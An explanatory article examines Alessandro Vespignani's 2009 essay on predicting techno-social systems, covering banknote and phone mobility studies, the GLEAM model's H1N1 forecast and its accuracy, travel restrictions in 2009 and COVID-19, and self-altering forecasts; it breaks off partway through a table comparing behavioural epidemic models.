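# Alessandro Vespignani's 2009 essay "Predicting the Behavior of Techno-Social Systems"

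## What the essay claimed and why it took weather forecasting as its model

*Predicting the Behavior of Techno-Social Systems* is a four-page essay by the physicist Alessandro Vespignani, published in *Science* on 24 July 2009. It argues that new data, network theory and large computer simulations are bringing scientists close to real prediction of systems in which people and technology depend on each other, such as the Internet, or air travel and the epidemics that spread along it. Vespignani, then at Indiana University and the Institute for Scientific Interchange in Turin, wrote it as a Perspective, the journal's format for short commentary. It appeared in a special section on complex systems and networks during the swine flu pandemic. Ten years later he presented the argument to general readers in a book, *L'algoritmo e l'oracolo* ("The Algorithm and the Oracle").

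Vespignani uses "techno-social system" to mean a large infrastructure whose operation and growth depend on the people who use it. His examples are the Internet, the World Wide Web, WiFi, transport networks and power grids. He was also thinking about the financial system. *Economic Networks* (Schweitzer, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2009), which he co-wrote in the same issue, took the economic crisis of the time as a sign that nobody properly understood how credit, trade and supply chains are connected.

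### The weather analogy

The argument starts from records of what people do. Researchers look for regular patterns in the records and describe them mathematically. They build models on those descriptions, feed in current data and run the models forward to anticipate trends, estimate risks and eventually manage events. Vespignani wrote that, given the right data, such models can achieve the predictability people ask of them even in very complex settings.

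Vespignani offered weather forecasting as proof that a complex system can be predicted. Supercomputers combine current observations with huge libraries of past weather data to simulate what the atmosphere will do next. He conceded that people complain about the daily forecast, but the same methods project the path and strength of hurricanes, and the warnings save thousands of lives. He asked why nobody could forecast with similar success where and when the next pandemic would strike, or how the Internet's growth and stability would change once billions of people in China and India came online.

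Vespignani gives two reasons why society is harder to forecast than the weather. Weather models rest on the physical laws that govern fluids and gases, while models of society have to start from limited knowledge of human behaviour. Satellites also photograph atmospheric turbulence, but in 2009 no instrument measured worldwide how people move, how a sense of risk spreads through a population, or how readily people adopt new habits.

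New data can supply missing measurements but not, by themselves, laws, and most of Vespignani's optimism concerns the measurements. Weather forecasters can also check their predictions against the outcome every day, whereas a pandemic comes a few times in a century. Vespignani did not discuss this advantage, but he did point out that people, unlike the weather, may act on a prediction once they learn of it. He called this kind of social adaptation the major roadblock.

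### From social atoms to aggregate states

Vespignani hoped to base prediction on large numbers of people rather than on laws of individual behaviour. He argued that social science could now move from studying the "social atom" and "social molecules" (small groups) to studying what he called social aggregate states, which are social systems of millions of people that researchers can describe in space and time. He compared this to the move in physics from studying atoms and molecules to studying the physics of matter. Physicists can work out when water will freeze without following each molecule. The same elements, in large numbers and under different forces, behave quite differently in bulk, and the bulk behaviour is often easier to calculate. He added that the new field would also share the hard problems of the physics of matter, including turbulence.

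Vespignani credited the ambition to earlier social scientists, citing a 1937 article by George Lundberg and M. Lawsing. Lundberg was an American sociologist who held that the methods of natural science could be applied to social life. His own studies show how little data he had to work with. For a study of leisure in Westchester, according to AIER's *Essays in Honor of George A. Lundberg* (2017), he persuaded about 2,400 people to keep diaries of their activities for between one and seven days. With Mary Steele he then charted who chose whom in a Vermont village, and found that people tended to choose others of their own class or slightly above it, and that going to the same church mattered a good deal. Both studies collected data on individuals. By 2009, on Vespignani's account, machines had begun to record this kind of data automatically, for far more people and without their having to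 be asked.

One weakness of the physical analogy is that water molecules, unlike people, are all alike and do not learn, but it still proved attractive. *Prediction of Emerging Technologies* (2012), a study of how new fields of technology branch off in the network of citations between US patents, quotes the sentence about social atoms to state its own aims. The wider programme still has a following. In *Social Physics* (2026), Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, twenty-two people in all, set out a manifesto for the field.

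### Banknotes and phones

Vespignani borrowed the term "reality mining" for collecting machine-sensed data related to social behaviour. Much of this is proxy data, which are records made for another purpose and used in place of direct measurements. Researchers studying human movement had previously relied mostly on censuses and surveys, which were often incomplete or limited to one setting. Vespignani gave two examples of the data that had replaced them and briefly noted that such data raise serious privacy questions.

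Users of the website Where's George type in the serial number of a dollar bill and the place where they have it. In 2006, *The scaling laws of human travel*, by Brockmann, Hufnagel and Geisel, used just over a million reports of 464,670 bills to calculate how far each bill had moved between one report and the next. The distances had no typical length, whereas journeys would cluster around one if people spread through a country as ink spreads through water. Over intervals of up to four days, the probability P(r) that a bill turned up at distance r followed a power law, P(r) ∝ r^−(1+β), with β about 0.59, from 10 kilometres to the width of the United States. Doubling the distance cut the probability to about a third. Of the New York bills reported again within two weeks, 57.7% were still within 10 kilometres and 7.4% were more than 800 kilometres away.

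Jumps like these should have scattered the bills over the whole country in about 68 days. But of the Omaha bills that resurfaced after more than 100 days (289 on average), 19.1% were still within 50 kilometres of where they began. Brockmann and colleagues explained the delay by long rests between journeys, with durations that also follow a power law, and they combined the long jumps and long rests in a single random-walk model. In that model the typical distance grows roughly in proportion to time, so the bills still spread much faster than in ordinary diffusion, where distance grows only with the square root of time.

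But a banknote changes hands, so its path combines the trips of several people. González, Hidalgo and Barabási (2008), in *Understanding individual human mobility patterns*, avoided this problem by tracking mobile phones. They chose 100,000 people at random from more than six million anonymised users and, for six months, had the position of the nearest phone tower each time one of these people made or received a call or text. The pooled distribution of some 16 million displacements looked much like the one for banknotes. It had an exponent of 1.75, compared with 1.59 for banknotes, and a cut-off at around 400 kilometres.

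Unlike the bills, each person whose movements made up the curve kept to a bounded area and spent most of the time in a few places. The probability of finding someone back where they had started peaked after 24, 48 and 72 hours. González and colleagues wrote, "Dollar bills diffuse, but humans do not." Later work found the same regularity. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) describes a sample of 100,000 people in Portugal who often visited only 2.14 places on average.

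This is mostly encouraging for Vespignani's argument. Banknotes, though a crude proxy, nearly matched people's aggregate movement, as one would hope if aggregate states really are simpler than the people in them. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025), a review, still counts the banknote study among those that shaped the field. But the comparison also shows that a model can match the totals and misdescribe the people. This sometimes matters, because a commuter who catches an infection at work takes it home the same evening, and a model based on banknotes misses that regular return trip.

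### Networks of very unequal flows

The essay's main figure shows why Vespignani thought that the study of movement needed a theory of networks. It compares the airline network of the continental United States, the commuting network between US counties, and the movement of phones between towers inside one large city. For each network, he plotted how common it is for a link to carry a given number of travellers. In all three, most flows are small and a few are very large. The busiest link carries from about a thousand to about ten million times as many people as the quietest, depending on the network.

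The networks also differ in shape. Airline routes are mostly long, while commuting links join neighbouring places and look almost like a grid. The average daily flow of commuters is about ten times that of airline passengers. Together, the networks form what Vespignani called a multiscale network, with links from a few hundred metres to thousands of kilometres long and flows that differ by several orders of magnitude.

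That summer, Vespignani's own group was studying how commuting and air travel spread disease. In *Multiscale mobility networks and the large scale spreading of infectious diseases*, Balcan, Colizza and colleagues (2009), with Vespignani as senior author, gathered commuting data from 29 countries. They found that, for areas of a given size, the number of commuters falls by about 63% with every 82 kilometres of distance. A commuter's visit lasts about a third of a day, and an air traveller's about two weeks. A simulation with one-day steps therefore suits air travel but misses commuters' round trips, while one with steps short enough for commuting is hard to combine with worldwide air traffic. In the group's epidemic simulator, airline traffic largely determined the worldwide pattern of spread, even though it was much smaller than commuter traffic.

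Such systems are hard to predict because no typical link can stand for the rest, so calculations with averages go wrong, and because what happens at one scale depends on events at all the others. Vespignani wanted layered models, with different assumptions and levels of detail at each scale, like those physicists already used for fluids and solids. Their success depends on how the analyst first represents the system as a network. *Revisiting the foundations of network analysis* (2009), an article in the same special section, warned that the method works only if that representation is right for the problem.

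Vespignani argued that unequal flows also create an opportunity, because when a few parts of a system matter enormously, a well-aimed intervention can do a lot. His example was the power grid, where a failed node's load shifts to other nodes, which may fail in turn. In *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, Motter and Lai had shown in a simple model that the loss of a single heavily loaded node can bring down a large part of a network. In 2004 Motter proposed a defence in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, which was to deliberately switch off more nodes as soon as the first failure occurs.

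In Motter's model, every node sends one packet to every other node along the shortest path, and a node's load is the number of packets that pass through it. A node fails if its load exceeds λ times its normal level, where λ is at least 1. Motter simulated networks of 5,000 nodes with 50% spare capacity (λ = 1.5) and removed the five most heavily loaded nodes, or 0.1% of the total. The resulting cascade left about 6% of the network connected. When he repeated the attack but removed a share of the least loaded nodes before the cascade could spread, about 60% stayed connected.

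The defence works because nodes differ in how much traffic they create and how much they handle. A node at the edge of the network sends and receives packets over long routes but passes on few for others, so it creates more traffic than it handles. Removing it relieves the centre and hardly affects the connections between the remaining nodes. Removing too few nodes doesn't stop the cascade, however, and if too many are removed, the removals themselves cause most of the damage.

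The result is a convincing demonstration that network structure can suggest a remedy nobody would guess, but it is weaker support for predicting techno-social systems. Motter tested the idea on simulated random networks in which packets take the shortest path, whereas electric current divides among all the available lines according to the laws of circuits. The model also contains no people, so it shows what mathematics can do only for the technical half of a techno-social system, and Vespignani found the social half harder to predict.

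### The promises and the press release

Vespignani ended by suggesting that forecasting infrastructures might help to design better systems for distributing energy, plan "traffic-free cities", anticipate demand for Internet connections and manage resources in health emergencies. He counted both forecasts and scenarios as prediction. Anticipating demand calls for a forecast, a statement of what will probably happen. Someone designing a grid or planning a city needs scenarios, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions and can be useful even if those assumptions never come true.

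Vespignani worded his key claims carefully. He wrote that the new framework "brings us closer to achieving true predictive power", that the integrated approach may still be in its infancy, and that "it now seems possible to imagine" the forecasting infrastructures. Indiana University was bolder in its press release of 23 July, *Technology on way to forecasting humanity's needs* (2009), which announced that the advances "will enable humans to achieve true predictive power in areas never before imagined". Vespignani had asked how new Chinese and Indian users would affect the Internet's growth and stability; the university promised predictions of their "economic and social effects". He had written about resources for health emergencies, but a remark attributed to him in the release refers to "the world's resources". The release does set out the obstacles he had listed, further down. The web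 page of his own research centre, CNetS's *Technology on way to forecasting humanity's needs, Vespignani reports in Science*, reproduced only the opening claims.

Universities and institutes often write this way about their own research. In the Max Planck Society's announcement of the banknote study, Theo Geisel, one of its physicists, hoped that the study would "drastically improve predictions" of how epidemics spread. Northeastern University, Vespignani's later employer, credited him in *The psychic art of supercomputing* (2012) with having forecast the course of swine flu "with surprising accuracy". Vespignani himself was not always so guarded. During the pandemic, he gave a talk at the University of Oxford under the essay's title. According to the abstract, simulations already make it possible to anticipate a pandemic's spread and predict the traffic of successful websites.

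According to the Indiana release, scientists would one day predict "the exact location and number of airline flights to cancel" to halt a pandemic. This conflicts with the essay, in which Vespignani wrote that travel restrictions alone cannot contain a global epidemic unless they cut worldwide mobility at least tenfold.

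## From travel data to a forecast of an epidemic's spread

Vespignani bases his claim about travel restrictions on a contrast between the Black Death and modern epidemics. In the fourteenth century the plague crossed Europe as a wave, which diffusion equations describe well enough. The time it took to reach a town depended mostly on the distance from the most recently infected towns. Modern epidemics spread along air routes, so a distant city with many flights can catch a disease before a nearby village does. Vespignani illustrated this with a simulated pandemic that starts in Hanoi. His figure shows some 3,200 populations as points, with arrows for the infection's paths and colours for the order in which it arrived. The pattern looks like a branching tree rather than a widening circle.

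The simulation came from a model his group had published in 2007. By the summer of 2009, the group had a successor to that model, GLEAM (the Global Epidemic and Mobility model), and could try it on a real pandemic.

### How GLEAM works

GLEAM is a metapopulation model, made up of many local populations that each have their own epidemic and are joined by the people who travel between them. *Real-time numerical forecast of global epidemic spreading* (Tizzoni, Bajardi and colleagues, 2012) describes how it is built. The program starts with a map of the world's population, divided into cells a quarter of a degree across, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. It assigns each cell to the nearest airport, within distance limits, which produces 3,362 areas in 220 countries. Airline databases give the number of seats on every connection, and the group's commuting data cover the shorter journeys.

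The simulation advances one day at a time. Each day it moves air passengers between areas at random, in numbers that match the airline data. Because commuters return home within the day, GLEAM leaves them where they live and instead raises the risk of infection in each area according to its commuting links with infected neighbours.

The model places everyone in an area in one of six states. A susceptible person who catches the virus is latent (infected but not yet infectious) for 1.1 days on average, then infectious for 2.5 days, then immune. Infectious people fall into three groups: those without symptoms, those with symptoms who still travel, and those too ill to travel. For swine flu, the team assumed that a third of infected people have no symptoms and are half as infectious as the rest, and that half of those with symptoms stay at home. The model has no households, schools or age groups,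 so everyone in an area is equally likely to meet everyone else.

These assumptions fix the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible:

R0 = (β/μ)[rp + (1 − p)]

Here β is the rate at which a person with symptoms infects others, μ is the recovery rate (so 1/μ is the average infectious period), p is the share of infected people without symptoms, and r is how infectious they are compared with people who have symptoms. The square bracket is the average infectiousness of the two groups. With r = 0.5 and p = 0.33 it equals 0.835, so the team's eventual estimate of R0 = 1.75 implies that β/μ is about 2.1. This means someone with symptoms infects about 2.1 others, and someone without symptoms infects about half as many.

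Flu spreads more easily in winter. Outside the tropics, GLEAM multiplies R0 by a seasonal factor:

α(t) = ½[αmax + αmin + (αmax − αmin) cos(2π(t − tmax)/365)]

In the northern hemisphere the seasonal factor peaks on 15 January (tmax) and reaches its minimum on 15 July; in the southern hemisphere the dates are reversed. The team set αmax at 1.1 and estimated αmin at about 0.65. Before immunity lowers it, the reproduction number in a northern country is then 1.14 in mid-July, 1.53 in mid-October and 1.93 in mid-January, while in the tropics it is 1.75 all year.

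The model treats infections, recoveries and journeys as chance events that happen to whole people. *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern* (Colizza and Vespignani, 2007) explains why. In equations that track only averages, a hundredth of an infected person can board a plane and start an epidemic at its destination. In reality, an infected person either boards or doesn't, and an outbreak may die out before anyone carries it further. Because every run turns out differently, the team ran each set of assumptions about 2,000 times and took a median and a range from the results. For one simulated year, these runs took three to five hours on 20 processors.

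### The forecast for autumn 2009

To forecast the pandemic, the team needed values for R0 and for the summer minimum of the seasonal factor. Case counts were unreliable, because early studies suggested that Mexico had confirmed at most a tenth of its cases. In *Seasonal transmission potential and activity peaks of the new influenza A(H1N1)*, Balcan, Hu and colleagues (2009) instead used the dates on which the first cases appeared in other countries, which were more reliable because health authorities were watching their borders closely.

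The simulated epidemics began near La Gloria in Mexico on 18 February 2009. For each candidate value of R0, Balcan and colleagues calculated the probability that the virus would reach each of twelve countries on the date it actually did, and multiplied the twelve probabilities together. The product was highest at R0 = 1.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.64 to 1.88. They then compared simulated and real arrival dates in the 93 countries that the virus had reached by 18 June, and found that a summer minimum between 0.6 and 0.7 matched best. The work took a million simulated epidemics and two million minutes of processor time, or nearly four years on a single processor.

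The estimate of R0 was less certain than its confidence interval implies. If the first cases had arrived a week before anyone noticed them, the best estimate would have been 1.87. Varying the average infectious period between 1.1 and 4 days moved the estimate between 1.4 and 2.1.

The forecast appeared on 10 September, seven weeks after the essay. It put the peak between 25 September and 9 November in North America and between 14 October and 21 November in western Europe, whereas seasonal flu in the northern hemisphere usually peaks between January and March. Mass vaccination was unlikely to begin before mid-October, so it would come too late to slow the wave. Balcan and colleagues suggested treating patients systematically with antiviral drugs. In their simulations, this delayed the peak by about four weeks in countries with large enough stocks, such as Germany and Spain.

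They described their baseline as a worst case, in which governments took no further measures. It was strictly a scenario, although people soon used its peak dates as a forecast. The estimates of how many people would be infected were much less precise. With a summer minimum of 0.6, between 5% and 7% of Americans would have caught the virus by 15 October, compared with between 24% and 30% with a minimum of 0.7. Both values were within the range that fitted the data.

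### How the forecast did

Tizzoni and colleagues later compared the predicted peaks with surveillance data from 48 countries in the northern hemisphere. The real peak fell within the predicted range in 87% of them and missed it by at most two weeks in the other six. This is a good result for a forecast based on data that ended in June. The seasonal factor alone would have put the peak in mid-January, so the early date came from the estimated transmissibility and the pattern of travel.

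The ranges were several weeks wide, however. The single most likely week was within two weeks of the actual peak for half the countries and within four weeks for 95%. The rank correlation between predicted and observed peaks was 0.48, so the model was only moderately good at predicting the order in which countries would peak. School holidays, which GLEAM left out, may account for some of the errors. In France, a two-week break interrupted the autumn rise in cases.

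The modellers were also assessing their own work, since all nine people who wrote the 2012 assessment had co-written the 2009 forecast. In their favour, the forecast was published before the autumn peaks, and the surveillance data came from national health agencies. The modellers were also open about what went less well.

The predicted attack rates (the share of the population that falls ill) were mostly higher than blood surveys and several surveillance systems found, though close to the official estimates for the United States. One cause was the assumption that everyone in an area mixes equally. In an earlier comparison for Italy, GLEAM and a model that simulated individual people produced similar timing but systematically different epidemic sizes. Another cause was missing data. In the summer of 2009, nobody knew that about a third of people over 60 already had some protection from older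 flu strains, what share of infections caused no symptoms, or how many people would accept a vaccine. Vaccine uptake eventually ranged from 0.6% in the Czech Republic to 60% in Sweden.

Vaccination and prior immunity had little effect on the timing. Adding the real vaccination campaigns to the model moved the peaks by no more than a day, because most doses arrived after the wave was under way. Adding prior immunity reduced the number of susceptible people, but the re-estimated R0 (1.8) compensated for this. The seasonal estimate affected the timing far more. With the strong summer dip typical of ordinary flu (a minimum of 0.1), the model would have put the peak about six weeks later, at the beginning of 2010.

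Vespignani had argued that prediction needs the whole multiscale network, and Tizzoni and colleagues tested this by running GLEAM with only the 500 busiest airports and no commuting. Those airports handle about 80% of the world's air traffic, but the reduced model covered only 126 countries instead of 220, including 20 of the 56 in Africa. The best estimate of R0 fell to 1.5, and epidemic peaks typically shifted by about three weeks. Paris and Atlanta peaked 20 to 45 days earlier than in the full model, and Shenzhen peaked 45 days later. Some of the shift arose because the outbreak had to start in Mexico City in the reduced model, but large differences remained when the full model started there too. Comparing two versions of a model shows how sensitive the forecast is to the travel data, but doesn't directly measure how much accuracy it lost.

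### What cutting travel achieves

A short calculation shows why travel restrictions do so little on their own. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people who leave each day depends on the number of cases multiplied by the amount of travel. If a government cuts travel to a fraction f of its normal level, the flow of infected travellers is back where it was once cases have grown by a factor of 1/f. With cases doubling every T days, the delay is

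delay = T × log₂(1/f)

If cases double every 3 days, cutting travel by 90% delays the epidemic's arrival elsewhere by about 10 days, the time cases take to grow tenfold (3.32 doublings × 3 days). Cutting travel by 99% adds only about another 10 days.

During the 2009 pandemic, for example, air travel to and from Mexico fell by about 40% in May, partly because of official restrictions and partly because people chose not to travel. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread*, used GLEAM to estimate that this delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average. A 90% cut would have delayed it by about two weeks, enough time to prepare hospitals but not to make a vaccine.

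Other groups' models mostly agree. A 2014 review, *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, lists a study by Scalia Tomba and Wallinga in which travel cuts of 90%, 99% and 99.9% delayed an epidemic by 11.5, 23 and 35 days, in equal steps as the formula predicts. But in a study by Hollingsworth and colleagues, which Vespignani cited, the delay jumped from 13 days for a 90% cut to 133 days for a 99% cut. The formula assumes that cases keep doubling, but when travel is rare enough, the outbreak at the source may peak before exporting many cases, and the delay becomes much longer. With still less travel, the disease may never spread widely.

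Colizza and Vespignani calculated where that point lies. They treated each local population as if it were a single patient and asked how many other populations it infects. If all populations are alike, the answer is

R* = (R0 − 1) × (mNa/μ) × (k − 1)/k

where N is the number of people in each population, a is the share of them who catch the disease during the local outbreak, m is the probability that a person travels on a given day, and k is the number of neighbouring populations. The middle term is the number of infected people who leave during the outbreak. When R0 is only slightly above 1, the chance that one of them starts a new outbreak is roughly R0 − 1. The last term leaves out the neighbour from which the infection came. If R* is below 1, the disease cannot reach a large part of the network, even though R0 is above 1 and each local outbreak can grow. Colizza and Vespignani call this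 limit the global invasion threshold.

Their worked example is a mild flu with R0 = 1.1 and an infectious period of three days. If all populations have similar connections, the disease spreads widely only when more than about 20 people travel per day. The real airline network has a few hubs with very many connections, which lowers the threshold to about 0.003 travellers per day on a route, or roughly one a year. Even the quietest air route carried about 0.01 a day, which is above that threshold.

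Colizza and Vespignani concluded that traffic would have to fall by more than a factor of ten, which is one of the sources for the essay's claim. The figure is rough, because the formula holds only for R0 close to 1 and the threshold depends heavily on R0. The threshold at an R0 of 1.2 is less than a third of that at 1.1, so traffic would have to fall by a factor more than three times as large. Vespignani did write "at least", and a tenfold cut is far too small for a more contagious flu. In *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (2006), Cooper, Pitman and colleagues at Britain's Health Protection Agency simulated a pandemic in 105 cities. Most cities had little chance of escaping it even when 99.9% of air travel from affected cities stopped.

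The same logarithm weakens the essay's contrast between old epidemics and new ones. If a tenfold cut in travel delays an epidemic so little, a tenfold increase can't speed it up much. Cooper and colleagues found that the roughly tenfold growth of air traffic since 1968 would bring a flu pandemic's peak forward by only one to two months in most cities. Michael Clemens and Thomas Ginn, in a study quoted in Mother Jones' *Do International Travel Restrictions Halt the Spread of Pandemics?* (2020), compared four pandemics between 1889 and 2009. The time each took to reach the median person on earth varied by just six weeks, although the first spread before there were aeroplanes. Air routes strongly influence where an epidemic goes next, but they have changed its overall speed less than the essay implies.

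### Closed borders during COVID-19

China stopped travel to and from Wuhan on 23 January 2020. A team led by Vespignani used GLEAM to estimate the effect (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020, *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*). They put R0 at 2.57 and the doubling time at 4.2 days. They estimated that the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because infected travellers had already carried the virus to other cities. The effect abroad was larger at first. About 86% of the infections that China exported had come from Wuhan, and the ban cut exported infections by 77%. Within two or three weeks they were rising again, mainly from Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen.

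Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated restrictions on all travel to and from mainland China. Cutting travel by 90% delayed the epidemic in China by no more than two weeks. By 1 March, other countries would still have been detecting 35 imported cases a day, compared with 170 under a 40% cut. If people in China also became 25% less likely to pass on the virus, the 40% cut left 26 imported cases a day, fewer than the 90% cut alone.

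These figures come from the same group and model as the original claim, but there is some outside support. The model's projections for Chinese provinces correlated well (0.74) with the cases the provinces reported. In a separate analysis of the Chinese outbreak, *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* (2020), Tian and colleagues found that the Wuhan restrictions came too late to stop the virus from reaching 262 cities within 28 days.

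Nearly every government then closed its borders to some degree. Shiraef, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?*, recorded more than a thousand closures and matched countries that introduced one with similar countries that had not. They found no sign that closures slowed the growth of cases over the next five weeks, and were surprised that this was also true of islands. Domestic lockdowns were associated with slower growth. Most closures began in March 2020, when the virus was already in the countries closing their borders, and nearly all made exceptions for citizens, workers or particular countries. Another comparison of countries, *Assessing global border controls*, found that strict controls did not necessarily slow the first wave if governments adopted them late.

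Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, which compared excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) in 193 countries during 2020 and 2021. Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan had explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it. Together they had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, after adjustment for age, while the other countries averaged 166.5 more. Longer border closures were correlated with lower excess mortality among islands (−0.62), but not elsewhere. The link weakened when Boyd and colleagues adjusted for corruption, so good government may explain part of the apparent benefit.

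The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Shiraef and colleagues measured whether a closure slowed an epidemic over the following weeks, which is a poor test of whether an island can keep a virus out for a year or more. The successful islands also went well beyond the tenfold cut in Vespignani's essay, because they quarantined the few travellers they still admitted. All five countries that pursued elimination combined border controls with measures such as testing, contact tracing and isolation, and most used lockdowns when the virus got in.

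## When people react to the epidemic and to the forecast

GLEAM did not predict how people in China would react to the outbreak, so the modellers who simulated the Wuhan travel ban had to assume how much more careful people would become. Vespignani had identified this gap in his 2009 essay, under the heading "The Toughest Challenge".

Vespignani wrote that data from normal times describe a steady state, and that a model built on them can forecast what happens while that state lasts. A pandemic or a natural disaster drives behaviour "out of equilibrium into unknown territory". Published predictions also become part of the system they describe, because people react to them. He also had ethical concerns, that measures based on a forecast could favour some groups over others and that a wrong forecast could lead to costly or unethical controls that achieve nothing. He thought that better models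 could partly solve some of these problems, but that people's reactions to predictions raised new ones.

Vespignani argued that researchers should collect large-scale data, for example from mobile phones and Twitter, on how information and reactions spread during a crisis. They should also write formal models of how awareness of a risk changes behaviour, and build monitoring systems that supply these models with data in real time.

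### Forecasts that change the outcome

People may stay at home because their neighbours are ill, or because they have seen a forecast that their neighbours soon will be. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, compared these reactions in a simple epidemic model. In one version, people reduce their contacts as the number of infected people rises, and in the other they respond to a continually updated forecast of the epidemic's peak. Reacting to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and reacting to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. The forecast also gave people more time to respond. These percentages come from illustrative model settings, not from a real outbreak.

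Publishing a forecast can make it wrong, as a toy example shows. Suppose that 60% of a town will catch a disease if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of f% makes people careful enough to lower the figure to (60 − f/2)%. If the forecaster publishes 60%, only 30% fall ill. If the forecaster publishes 30%, people take fewer precautions than they would after a 60% forecast, and 45% fall ill. The only forecast that comes true is 40%, since 60 − 40/2 = 40.

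In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions made reliable economic forecasts impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, replied that a forecast can change events and still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. It assumes that the outcome lies between fixed limits, such as 0% and 100%, and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so for at least one forecast in that range, the outcome must equal the forecast.

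The proof shows that such a forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know how people will react and how much they will believe the forecast. If the people in the toy town react only half as strongly, the outcome is 60 − f/4 %, and the forecast that comes true is 48%. A published forecast of 40% would then lead to an outcome of 50%.

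A small change in the forecast may also change the outcome abruptly, because governments often act at a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example based on COVID-19. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%. The outbreak is certain without distancing and never happens with it. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to no outbreak, and any other forecast leads to one, so no forecast is correct.

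Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting the outcome under each policy, for example a large outbreak without distancing and no outbreak with it. Both forecasts hold whatever the government decides, which is a good argument for publishing scenarios. But the method is reliable only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the stated condition. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home voluntarily, a scenario that mentions only government policy can still be wrong.

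Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that by choosing between forecasts at random, a forecaster can be right on average even when outcomes jump in response to small changes in the forecast. Such forecasts may be useless. In the threshold example, the forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 49% or 51%. Outbreaks would follow about half the time, as forecasts of roughly 50% imply, but nobody would learn anything from them. Perdomo's method also relies on repeated cases, and pandemics are rare.

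A forecaster may prefer an inaccurate forecast if it means fewer people fall ill. In the toy town, 30% of people fall ill after a false forecast of 60%, compared with 40% after an accurate forecast. In Record and Pershing's model, too, an exaggerated forecast could lower the peak further than an accurate one, while an underestimate raised it. They asked whether forecasters should therefore exaggerate, but noted that trust grows or erodes over a series of forecasts.

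Even an honest warning can reduce public trust if people act on it. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Pandemics*, call this the prevention paradox, in which successful control leaves most people knowing nobody who is ill, so they may conclude that the authorities overreacted. In March 2020, Imperial College London published projections that millions would die without social distancing. According to Record and Pershing, the United States and Britain took significant national action only afterwards. The projections were for a scenario without distancing, so the lower death toll did not refute them.

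### Three models of a cautious public

Modellers have made more progress with people's reaction to the disease itself. Perra, Balcan, Vespignani and colleagues (2011) argued in *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models* that models without this reaction can do very well in mild epidemics but are of limited use when fear of the disease changes behaviour. The 2009 pandemic was mild, which may be one reason GLEAM did well. In 2025 Vespignani contrasted epidemics with the weather in Northeastern University's *COVID data revolutionized disease projection models. Northeastern researchers explain what’s next*. "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway," he said, whereas an epidemic changes course when people protect themselves.

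For years there was little evidence on which model of behaviour was best. A review of studies from 2010 to 2015 found that only about 15% used data to set or check their assumptions about behaviour. The COVID-19 pandemic provided far more data. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) used it to compare three models of the first wave in eight cities (Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro and Santiago de Chile) and the South African province of Gauteng. The models describe the disease in the same way but differ in how behaviour alters the infection rate (the rate at which susceptible people catch the virus).

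The first model relies on Google's mobility reports, which used phone data to show how visits to different kinds of places had changed. If visits change by m% on average, the model multiplies the infection rate by

(1 − |m|/100)²

Visits are squared because contacts depend on how many people are out and on how many others they can meet, so halving visits cuts infections to a quarter. To make a forecast, Gozzi and colleagues assumed that mobility would stay at its last observed level.

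The second model uses no mobility data. Instead, susceptible people join a cautious group at the rate

a(1 − e^(−bD))

where D is the number of deaths reported the day before, b is how sensitive people are to deaths, and a is the highest rate the model allows. Cautious people are less likely to catch the virus. They go back to normal at the rate c(S + R)/N, where c is how readily people drop their precautions and (S + R)/N is the share of the population that is either susceptible and not cautious, or recovered. Caution therefore fades faster when more people are behaving normally.

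The third model has no separate group and multiplies everyone's infection rate by

1/(1 + gD + hT)

where T is the total number of deaths reported so far, and g and h are how strongly people react to recent and to past deaths. Because T never falls, part of the damping is permanent.

Gozzi and colleagues fitted each model to weekly deaths up to a certain date, forecast the next four weeks, then moved the date forward by a week and repeated this. They judged the forecasts by the weighted interval score (WIS), an error measure for forecasts given as ranges. For a single range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width, u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. A 90% range of 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 if the outcome is 150, but 100 + 20 × 20 = 500 if it is 220. The WIS combines the scores of several ranges,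 and lower is better. They divided each model's WIS by that of a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level, so a ratio below 1 means the model had a lower error than the baseline.

| Model in Gozzi and colleagues | Median relative WIS | Forecasts that beat the baseline | Places where BIC ranks it first | R0 for Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.64 | nearly 70% | 4 | 1.87 |
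| Mobility data | 0.67 | 60% | 5 | 4.20 |
| Damping by deaths | 0.83 | 58% | 0 | 1.77 |

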